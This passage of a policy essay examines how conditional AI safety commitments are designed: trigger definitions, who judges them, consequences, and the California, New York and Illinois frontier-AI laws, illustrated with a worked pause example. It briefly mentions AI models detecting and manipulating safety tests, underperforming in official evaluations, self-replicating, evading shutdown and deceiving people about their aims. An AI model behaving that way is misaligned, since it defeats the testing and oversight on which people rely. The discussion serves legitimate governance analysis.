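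Precise triggers go out of date, and vague ones let the company decide whether they have been met. Anthropic's early policy specified a sixfold safety margin and an exact test schedule. In October 2024 it replaced much of this with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, because the science could not yet justify exact margins. It also turned one trigger, a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt, into a checkpoint that only prompts more tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework drew criticism for being too vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that its sections on safeguards do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

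Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard such terms can be to write. The old version covered a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

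METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. On a plain reading, that comes very close to meeting the second condition. But Anthropic measures progress against the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI, and METR may have used a different baseline. Two honest readers could still disagree about whether the event has happened, even though the definition is several sentences long.

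Tests can also mislead because someone has gamed them or the tester did not try hard enough. A company can get a model judged safe by prompting it badly or denying it tools. A harmless model can also fail if it has memorised the answers from its training data. Anthropic expects that models may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them. One warning sign is that a model does worse in official tests than users find it does in their work.

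The parties could also avoid relying on laboratories by naming a panel of forecasters and having the stronger duty begin when the panel's median forecast passes 5%. The sceptics in the 2023 study said that a change of mind among superforecasters would move them more than most other news. But whoever picks the panel has a lot of influence over the result, and panel members who know they can trigger a $200 billion duty may let that affect their forecasts.

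### Who decides that it has happened

Nearly all existing commitments leave the decision to the developer, because it knows the most about its own models and can act fastest. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. The board and an outside trust must also approve if the company justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that rivals' models already pose. Williams and Freund describe this arrangement, in which Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, as grading one's own homework.

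A company can also change who assesses its models. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An agreement that names a company's own team should therefore specify what happens if that team no longer exists.

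Outside testers have less to lose from an unwelcome finding. In November OpenAI let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and waiting before moving between jobs. These rules matter because few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. Restrictions on recombinant DNA research loosened quickly when nearly everyone who judged the evidence wanted to do the experiments.

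Paul and Mara could each choose a laboratory and let the two laboratories choose a third, as parties to commercial disputes often do with arbitrators. This takes longer, and the third laboratory will in effect decide every hard case, but neither Paul nor Mara could say afterwards that the other side had picked the laboratory that decided. The testers should report only whether the model copied itself and kept running, because if they must also order the pause, they will feel the pressure that Karnofsky describes.

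### What follows

A strong consequence protects people better if the event happens, but it also gives whoever bears it a stronger reason to deny that the event has happened. Karnofsky concluded that a good target is ambitious but achievable. Blocking dangerous requests was such a target, and Anthropic met it. Keeping a model safe from the best state hackers within a couple of years was not achievable, and the company's preparations for that level produced little urgency.

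The drafters can write a specific response into the agreement, or they can agree on a short list of responses and choose among them later. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework did something like the second, listing possible protections without tying each one to a threshold. A list makes it easier to respond to surprises. But people concerned about AI risk should be wary if the list includes "further study", because a divided committee will choose it.

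A company also has to consider its rivals. Under the old escape clause, Anthropic's safeguards started high and could fall if competitors did not match them. Anthropic now promises less at the start, as Williams and Freund note, but it promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors can contain the risk and its own safeguards are weaker. The new policy is hard to apply, since Anthropic rarely has good evidence about what its competitors are doing.

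A law that covers every company removes most of this difficulty within one country, so Paul and Mara's pause is easier to sustain as a law than as a pledge. Companies would still point to foreign rivals, though, and Paul may raise his estimate of the pause's cost to account for them.

### What follows if nothing happens

In the example, Paul puts the chance that 2030 will end without the finding at 95%, and Mara puts it at 50%, so the agreement has to cover this case too. It could let the conditional pause lapse, renew it for another period or relax some of the reporting requirements. An expiry date makes it easier for a sceptic to sign, while renewal protects those who are more worried if the finding comes in 2031.

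Sceptics will be tempted to read the quiet years as proof that the danger was imaginary, and the concerned may just predict a later date. Both sides can guard against this by writing down, when they sign, what they would conclude if the years were quiet. Paul said he would move from 1% to about 0.5%, and Mara from 20% to 8%. Both figures are well above the reporting duty's threshold of 0.04%, so neither has a reason to repeal it in 2031. Mara's 8% is also above the pause's 5% threshold, so she would still want a pause, and Paul should know this before he signs.

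The absence of a finding is informative only if someone has run the test. A company could avoid triggering the duty by not running the test, and a government could do so by cutting the laboratory's budget. The agreement should therefore require a minimum number of tests and extend the deadline if nobody has run them.

Regular reviews let the parties fix bad terms, but they also let a party under pressure weaken good ones. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes strengthened it, such as one letting the outside trust demand an external review. Karnofsky wishes people would judge each revision on its merits, because he thinks the field changes too fast for fixed promises. That is fair, but outsiders who relied on the earlier version get no say in the new one. An agreement between two sides could require both to consent to any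 change in the trigger, and could apply the change only to models whose tests have not yet begun.

### Three state laws

Three American states have passed laws that people can support without agreeing on a forecast. The laws took their form partly because a stricter California bill, SB 1047, failed. The governor vetoed it in 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes its successor, SB 53, as much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

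SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the official summary published by CalMatters, these large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that they must also update the framework every year. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

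The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on events close to this kind. A legislator who thinks extinction by AI is absurd can therefore vote for the law in good faith.

SB 53 also gives conditional commitments some legal force without setting the conditions itself. A large developer must describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities and what it does when a model reaches them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. The company may change the framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons for the change within thirty days.

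Companies have limited what this covers. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, and acknowledges that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026). Most of the more ambitious promises are still voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must then publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier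 AI* (2026). The audits partly address the complaint that AI companies check their own work.

In all three laws, a company's size or an incident triggers the duties. None of them has a provision like Paul and Mara's pause, in which a test result triggers a stronger duty. If auditors in Illinois find in 2028 that a model can evade shutdown, legislators will have to start a new argument about what to do.

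The review clause in SB 53 could help with this, but it is weak. A state agency must report to the legislature every year on whether to change key definitions, such as which models the law covers. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that the agency can only recommend changes, and argues that a federal law should let agencies set binding standards. A sceptic would probably oppose this, since an agency could then raise the cost of the law without another vote. Both might accept a compromise in which the legislature writes the stronger duty now and the agency decides only whether the event that triggers it has occurred.

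### Whether a condition only moves the dispute

Critics say that conditional terms postpone the argument without settling it. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) proposes a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would determine when AI comes too close to escaping human control. A reader complained that the institutes would have to work out the crucial details. OpenAI's December 2026 proposal for shared limits on AI development is open to the same criticism, because it leaves the exact threshold undecided.

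The objection is right about agreements like these, which have no trigger yet, but it is less persuasive against an agreement that names one. Arguing about whether a laboratory's result meets a written description is much easier than arguing about whether AI will destroy civilisation. Kate and Leo, in the earlier example, would never agree on whether a 60% failure rate meant that AI was dangerous, but they did agree that the rate was 60%, which is the only kind of agreement a trigger requires.

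The parties can also settle the wording before they know whom it will help. Paul expects the test to find nothing and Mara thinks it may well find something, so both have a reason to design it well. That reason disappears once the result is nearly in, as Anthropic's difficulties with its higher thresholds show. If the parties cannot agree on an event even at the start, that suggests no evidence they can foresee would change either side's mind.

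### Events that come too late

People concerned about AI risk worry more that a dangerous ability may appear before anyone has tested for it, or that a model may hide it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the triggers that people would have chosen in 2020, such as a model that deceives people or pretends to share their aims. It argues that models have since met or nearly met them all while development continued. Nobody signed those terms in 2020, but the example may show that people get used to each new ability as it comes, which is a good reason to write the trigger down early.

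Suppose, using Paul and Mara's figures, that the finding comes so late that a pause removes only 15% of the risk instead of 40%. Mara, who puts the risk at 32%, still thinks the pause is worth $280 billion more than it costs. Paul, who puts it at 10%, now thinks the pause would lose $50 billion. For him to think it worth the cost, it must remove at least 20% of the risk, while for Mara about 6% is enough. A late trigger therefore endangers the sceptic's support first, which gives a negotiator who wants a lasting agreement another reason to choose an early event as the trigger.

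The parties could agree on several steps, because an early event moves the sceptic less and so can justify only a modest duty. If a weaker warning sign would raise Paul's estimate of the risk to 3%, he would support the testing bill, whose threshold is 2%, and the pause could wait for the stronger finding. Anthropic has said it will publish proposals for a similar "regulatory ladder", with rules that tighten as the risk grows.

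A conditional law can also save time after the event, because a pause that the legislature has already voted for can begin as soon as the laboratory reports.

A conditional pause does not help if the catastrophe comes without any warning that a test could catch. Someone who expects that should not accept it as a substitute for an unconditional pause. They might still sign if they think an unconditional pause has no chance of passing whether or not they sign. Karnofsky concedes that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find any such framework cautious enough.
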